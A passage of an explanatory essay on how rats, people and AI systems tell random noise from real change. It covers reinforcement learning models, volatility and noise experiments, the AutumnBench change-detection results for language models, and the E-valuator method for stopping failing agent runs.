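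A Tileworld agent can see that a hole has vanished as soon as it looks, but the robot can't see the gravel even when it stops to think, and a single failure is weak evidence. A fixed schedule also doesn't depend on how the plan is going. The robot can instead update the gambler's wealth after every attempt, which takes one multiplication, and work through its options again only when the wealth passes a threshold. It can then stay bold until its results stop fitting the model, and become cautious at that point.

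## How well do animals, people and AI systems tell noise from change?

A rat that gets food every time it presses a lever soon stops pressing when the food stops. A rat that got food on only half its presses keeps going for longer. Psychologists call this the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. "Partial reinforcement" means occasional reward, and "extinction" is the period after rewards stop. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* credits the discovery to Humphreys and notes that most tests have used animals. According to *Affective–associative two-process theory*, research on the effect goes back to the 1940s and 1950s, and rewards in nature are normally occasional.

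### Why irregular rewards keep animals trying

The second rat's persistence makes sense if it has to work out whether the rewards have stopped. Suppose each press used to earn food with probability p. A press earns nothing with probability 1 − p if nothing has changed, and with probability 1 if the food has stopped. Each unrewarded press therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of a stop by 1/(1 − p).

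| Usual chance of food | Ratio per miss | Misses needed for 100 to 1 | Food expected in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 44 | 4.4 |

Animals trained with irregular rewards keep responding longer after the rewards stop. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* explains that a run without rewards is weaker evidence of change if rewards were already irregular, and credits this idea to Capaldi, to Gallistel and Gibbon, and to Courville and colleagues. It also describes a learning program by Redish and colleagues that showed the same effect and used the time since its last reward to estimate whether it was still in the same situation. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* similarly attributes the effect to a shift in the animal's beliefs about which hidden state the world is in.

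*Affective–associative two-process theory* attributes to Gallistel and Gibbon and to Nevin a related account, in which giving up depends on how many expected rewards the animal has missed. If a rat gives up after missing a fixed number, one used to getting food on half its presses should keep pressing 1.9 times as long as one used to getting it on 95% of them. Under the likelihood calculation, it should keep pressing about 4.3 times as long, ignoring rounding to whole presses. The two accounts make nearly the same predictions when rewards are rare.

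Amsel's *frustration theory* is a more distant alternative. As *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* describes it, an animal feels frustrated when it does not get a reward it expected. If rewards are irregular, the animal comes to expect this frustration and can learn to carry on despite it. An animal that was always rewarded has had no such practice. On this view, the second rat persists because it has learned to tolerate frustration, and it need not believe that more food is coming.

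These theories all predict persistence, so we can't use persistence alone to choose between them. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* suggests another test. If irregular rewards lead an animal to treat training and extinction as a single situation, the old behaviour should also be less likely to return after extinction, either with time or after a reminder.

### Noise and change call for opposite responses

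In 2005 the neuroscientists Angela Yu and Peter Dayan named the two kinds of uncertainty the rat faces. *Expected uncertainty* is unreliability the agent already knows about, such as the one failure in five that the robot's model predicts. *Unexpected uncertainty* arises when results differ so much from the agent's expectations that the environment may have changed. The more expected uncertainty there is, the more surprising the results must be before the agent should suspect a change.

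The robot's designers gave it the figure of 0.8, but a rat has to learn how unreliable the lever is from the same presses that might reveal a change. Piray and Daw study this harder problem in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (2021). Their learner estimates an average reward that can change over time. *Volatility* (v) is the variance of the change in that average from one step to the next. *Stochasticity* (s) is the variance of the random noise in each outcome.

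After each outcome, the learner updates its estimate by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate),

where α is the *learning rate*. At α = 0 the learner ignores the outcome, and at α = 1 it forgets everything before it. If the learner knows v and s, the best learning rate comes from a standard method called the *Kalman filter*:

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s).

Here w is the learner's remaining uncertainty after the previous outcome, measured as a variance. Each new outcome reduces the uncertainty to (1 − α)(w + v). After enough outcomes, the learning rate settles at a fixed level. The next table gives that level for the variances in Piray and Daw's simulations.

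| | Little noise (s = 1) | Much noise (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change (v = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Fast change (v = 1.5) | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A learner needs a higher learning rate when change is faster, because old outcomes go out of date sooner, and a lower one when there is more noise, because each outcome is less informative. But outcomes become more variable in both cases. In this model, the variance of the jump from one outcome to the next is v + 2s. If it rises from 2.5 to 3.5, change may have sped up, with v going from 0.5 to 1.5, or noise may have increased, with s going from 1 to 1.5.

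The order of the outcomes distinguishes noise from change. When the true average moves, later outcomes move with it, whereas a random error affects only one outcome. Piray and Daw point out that change therefore raises the correlation between successive outcomes and noise lowers it. An error that makes one outcome too high produces a jump up and then a jump down, so the product of two successive jumps averages −s, where s is the variance of the errors. The variance of the jumps is v + 2s, where v is the variance of the changes in the true average. If the jumps have a variance of 3.5 and the product averages −1, then s = 1 and v = 1.5. If the product averages −1.5, then s = 1.5 and v = 0.5.

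The order of results matters even more for a robot that records only successes and failures, because the variance of a yes-or-no result depends only on its average.

Piray and Daw's learner must estimate v and s, both of which may vary. Exact calculation is intractable, so the learner keeps many guesses about the two values, applies the Kalman filter to each, and gives more weight to guesses that predict the outcomes well. In 10,000 simulations of each combination in the table, it estimated both kinds of variability correctly and adjusted its learning rate in the right direction.

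The model also reconciles two findings that seem to conflict. In an experiment by Hall and Pearce, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate electric shock. Some then had a few trials with the tone but no shock. When the shock later became stronger, these rats learned about the new strength faster than rats that had not had these surprises. In the partial reinforcement effect, by contrast, surprises during training slow later learning.

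Hall and Pearce's rats had a long regular period and then a sudden break, which suggests change, whereas outcomes under partial reinforcement are irregular throughout, which suggests noise. Piray and Daw's model reproduces both results. For partial reinforcement, they compared a cue that brought a reward on half of all trials with one that always did. Models that can learn only about volatility treat the irregular rewards as constant change and wrongly predict that the animal will give up sooner.

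### Do people adjust in the right direction?

Timothy Behrens and colleagues published the best-known experiment on volatility in 2007. People repeatedly chose between two options and had to learn how likely each was to pay off. These chances stayed the same during a stable block of 120 trials, but the better option kept switching during a volatile block of 170 trials. Behrens and colleagues found higher learning rates in the volatile block, and many later studies used the same design.

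The finding may depend on how researchers estimate the learning rate. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) used models that estimate a separate learning rate for every trial, then averaged the rates within each block. The averages did not differ significantly between stable and volatile blocks (p = 0.92), though the paper suggests that the unequal block lengths may partly explain this. Such experiments also couldn't vary noise separately, because each choice was either rewarded or not.

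Matthew Nassar and colleagues asked people to predict a number that was the sum of a hidden value and a random error. The hidden value usually stayed the same but occasionally jumped, with a constant probability, and the typical size of the errors differed between blocks of trials. To do well, people had to compare each miss with the typical error. A miss of 20 is routine if the errors have a standard deviation of 20, but if the standard deviation is 5, the hidden value has probably jumped.

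People had lower learning rates in the noisier blocks, as they should. A learner that interpreted all variability as change would have had higher learning rates there. Learning rates also rose after jumps and were higher after large errors. According to Piray and Daw, however, neither line of research had varied noise and change in the same experiment, so neither could show whether people tell them apart when both are unknown.

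### Mistaking one for the other

A learner that can't recognise one source of variability will attribute its effects to the other. For example, suppose two simplified learners both start with the correct values for an environment, v = 0.5 and s = 1. The *noise-blind* learner always assumes that s is 1 and attributes any other variability to change, while the *change-blind* learner always assumes that v is 0.5 and attributes the rest to noise.

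| What happens | Correct learning rate | Noise-blind | Change-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noise rises to s = 3 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Change speeds up to v = 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

When noise rises to 3, the jumps between outcomes have a variance of 0.5 + 6 = 6.5. The noise-blind learner attributes only 2 of this to noise and concludes that v is 4.5. It then responds more to each random error when it should respond less. The change-blind learner makes the reverse mistake when the environment starts to change faster, concluding that outcomes have become unreliable and keeping its old estimate. Both learners therefore adjust in the wrong direction, as Piray and Daw also found in their full simulations.

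They see evidence for it in rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning from rewards and threats. In experiments by Holland and Gallagher, all the rats first learned that a light and then a tone came before food on half of all trials. For some rats, the tone later stopped coming on the trials without food. This shift made healthy rats learn faster than healthy rats whose training had stayed the same, but it made damaged rats learn more slowly. If the damage had merely stopped them from adjusting, the shift should have made no difference. Piray and Daw's model reproduces the reversal if the damaged rats treat volatility as low and constant.

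They also suggest that anxious people may be partly blind to noise and so mistake chance losses for signs of change. In support, they cite a study of 122 people by Huang and colleagues, in which anxious participants were more likely to switch after a loss. But Browning and colleagues found no significant overall effect of anxiety on the learning rate.

Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, tested these ideas on 2,532 people. In an online game, each participant moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden, moving bird while wind blew the bags off course. Four blocks combined a slow or fast bird with light or strong wind, and participants had to infer the bird's speed and the wind's strength from where the bags landed. If a bag landed 10 units to the right of the bucket and the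 participant moved the bucket 4 units toward it, the learning rate was 0.4.

On average, people did what the theory recommends. Their learning rates rose when the bird moved faster and fell when the wind was stronger, and both effects were highly significant. But individuals differed widely. Using thresholds from an earlier sample of 643 people, Fang and Piray put 526 participants in a group that responded clearly and correctly to both the bird's speed and the wind. Another 349 were noise-blind, with learning rates that rose with the wind, and 315 were change-blind, with learning rates that fell when the bird moved faster. More than half fitted none of the three groups. Each learning rate was estimated from a limited number of trials, so some people may have been grouped by chance, although membership required a clear result for both the bird's speed and the wind.

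Participants also filled in mental health questionnaires. The noise-blind group scored higher than the change-blind group on anxiety and depression. The change-blind group scored higher on a scale that mostly measured gambling and, to a lesser extent, compulsive buying, video gaming and other problems. A gambler who blames losses on bad luck and keeps betting to win the money back is making the change-blind mistake.

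The evidence is stronger for the link with gambling. In the whole sample, people who scored higher on the gambling scale raised their learning rates less when the bird moved faster. Fang and Piray found the same pattern when 723 of the participants later played two similar games with yes-or-no outcomes. Anxiety and depression were associated with a higher learning rate overall, but in the whole sample they were unrelated to how people responded to the wind. The evidence that anxious people confuse noise with change therefore comes mainly from the comparison between the two groups.

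The instructions also told participants that the bird and the wind were separate causes, so they only had to judge how strong each was. A stalled agent usually lacks this information. The robot has to judge how much of its shortfall is due to luck without knowing that gravel exists.

Fang and Piray suggest that the distinction between noise and change should affect planning too. An agent should plan less far ahead and replan more often when its environment changes fast, and weigh its evidence more carefully before acting when the environment is noisy.

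### Can AI systems say when a rule changed?

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well people and language models notice a change in a world they have explored. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small worlds made of coloured squares on a grid. Some resemble board or Atari games, while others imitate processes such as plant growth. In 17 of them, the same action in the same situation can have different results.

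The agent first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no reward, and can restart it at any time. It then has to predict a hidden part of the grid, produce a given arrangement of squares, or detect a change in the rules. In the *change-detection* task, the agent acts in a version of the world where one rule changes partway through. It reports when it notices the change, then looks back over the record and picks the first changed frame.

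If the change appears at step t* and the agent picks step t, the score is

- 0 if t is earlier than t* − 1,
- 1 if t is t* − 1 or t*,
- 1.377 / (1 − r e^{−r}) − 1.178 if t is later, where r = t/t*.

For a change at step 20, an answer of step 40 scores 0.71 and one of step 60 scores 0.44. A late answer never scores below about 0.2, but a false alarm scores zero.

| Model | Change detection | All three tasks |
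|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 15.7% |

These results are poor. Any answer given after the change scores at least 0.2. Warrier and colleagues also ran an agent that acts at random, and it triggered the change within 1,000 steps with an average probability of 0.80. If it had then picked the last frame every time, it would have scored at least 0.80 × 0.2 = 16%, which is more than three of the six models did. The same minimum implies that Qwen, which scored 7.7%, got zero on at least 60% of the tasks, either because it raised a false alarm or because it never gave a valid answer.

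Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether newer models had caught up. It was much better than the others at prediction (44.2%) and planning (55.8%), but no better than o3 or Gemini 2.5 Flash at detecting changes. Across the six models, overall AutumnBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores on a well-known programming benchmark, but for change detection alone the correlation was only 0.26. With so few models, these correlations are uncertain, and the results don't show how models released after Opus 4.6 would do.

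The human score was 90.2% over all three tasks, based on 517 people and 20 attempts at each problem. To allow for participants who made little effort, the researchers used the 80th percentile of the attempts at each problem, the score that about four-fifths of attempts did not exceed, instead of the average. Each model had one attempt at each problem. The comparison therefore favours people, although it would be surprising if this explained the whole gap.

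Part of the explanation may be how people explored. On average, restarts and deliberate pauses each made up 12.5% of the different actions people tried, but together made up less than 7% for each of the five original models. After a restart, people often repeated nearly the same actions, which makes it easier to see the effect of a single difference. People also triggered 92.5% of the rules in each world, compared with 69% to 83% for the models. Four of those five models scored significantly higher in worlds where they triggered more of the rules. Warrier and colleagues note that none of this proves that better exploration causes better scores.

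The models also sometimes detected that new observations contradicted the rules they had learned but kept using those rules, especially in the prediction task. Even with access to each world's true rules, a program that searched for changes by acting at random did significantly worse than people.

AutumnBench tests only the easiest case of telling bad luck from a wrong model. It defines the moment of change as the first observation that would have been *impossible* under the old rules, so an agent that knows those rules can be certain of the change from that one observation, even in a world with randomness. Every result that gravel produces is possible under the robot's model, so AutumnBench doesn't measure how well an agent would detect a hazard like gravel.

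### Predicting that a run will fail

Developers of AI agents often use a second model, called a *verifier*, to score each step of an agent's work. A low score suggests that the agent is heading for a wrong answer, but it doesn't show how often stopping at that score would interrupt a run that was going to succeed. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the scores into a test that limits these false alarms. It uses e-values and works much like the gambler who bets against the robot's model, but it tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed.

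1. Collect past runs, with the verifier's scores and a record of whether each run succeeded.
2. Use some of them to train a simple classifier for each step, which estimates the chance of failure from the scores so far.
3. Divide the odds of failure at that step by the odds before the run started. If half of all runs fail and the classifier now gives an 80% chance of failure, the ratio is 4.
4. Take the successful runs that the classifier wasn't trained on, find the highest ratio each one reached, and set a threshold that few of them exceeded.
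5. Stop any new run whose ratio passes the threshold.

If the ratios were exact, Ville's inequality would give the threshold without any past runs. The classifier only estimates them, so Sadhuka and colleagues use the past runs to allow for its errors. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of ever stopping a successful run is at most α. The overall false alarm rate is then at most α + δ. The proof requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs in step 4. Limiting the overall rate to 10%, with α = 9% and δ = 1%, requires at least 49 runs. Limiting it to 1%, with α = 0.9% and δ = 0.1%, requires at least 765.

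Tests of the method used three agents and six sets of mathematics problems and general questions. The following results are for a false alarm limit of 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts to answer.

| Method | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score alone | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
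| Verifier's score with a threshold from past runs | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

Of the two methods that stayed within the limit, E-valuator stopped more failing runs, and the same was true on the other datasets. It also stopped them sooner. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, failing runs lasted 5.5 steps on average with a limit of 30%, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods.

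The savings were more modest. On MATH, the agent kept 86% of its correct answers while using 84% of the *tokens*, the units of text a language model processes and developers pay for. Skipping 14% of the problems at random would have kept the same share of correct answers and used about 86% of the tokens. The best result on any dataset kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

The guarantee depends on new runs resembling past ones. If a website the agent relies on changes its layout after calibration, the old threshold no longer has a proven false alarm rate. The test can therefore become unreliable when the environment changes, which is one of the things an agent most needs to detect.

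Even when the assumption holds, an alarm doesn't show what is wrong. The classifier learns only from whether past runs succeeded or failed, so it treats a run that failed through bad luck the same as one that failed because the agent misunderstood the task. For example, if the robot's run counts as a success when it reaches at least 21 of the 30 waypoints, it starts with a 94% chance of success under its model. After reaching four of the first ten, it needs 17 of the remaining 20. The chance of that is down to 41% if the model is right, and almost zero if there is severe gravel.

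A good predictor of failure would raise an alarm in both cases, probably correctly. But in the earlier choice between routes, the robot should stay on its present route if its model is correct, even though it will probably miss its target, and take the detour if there is gravel. To choose, it has to compare the result of each attempt with what its model predicted, as EMPIRIC does.
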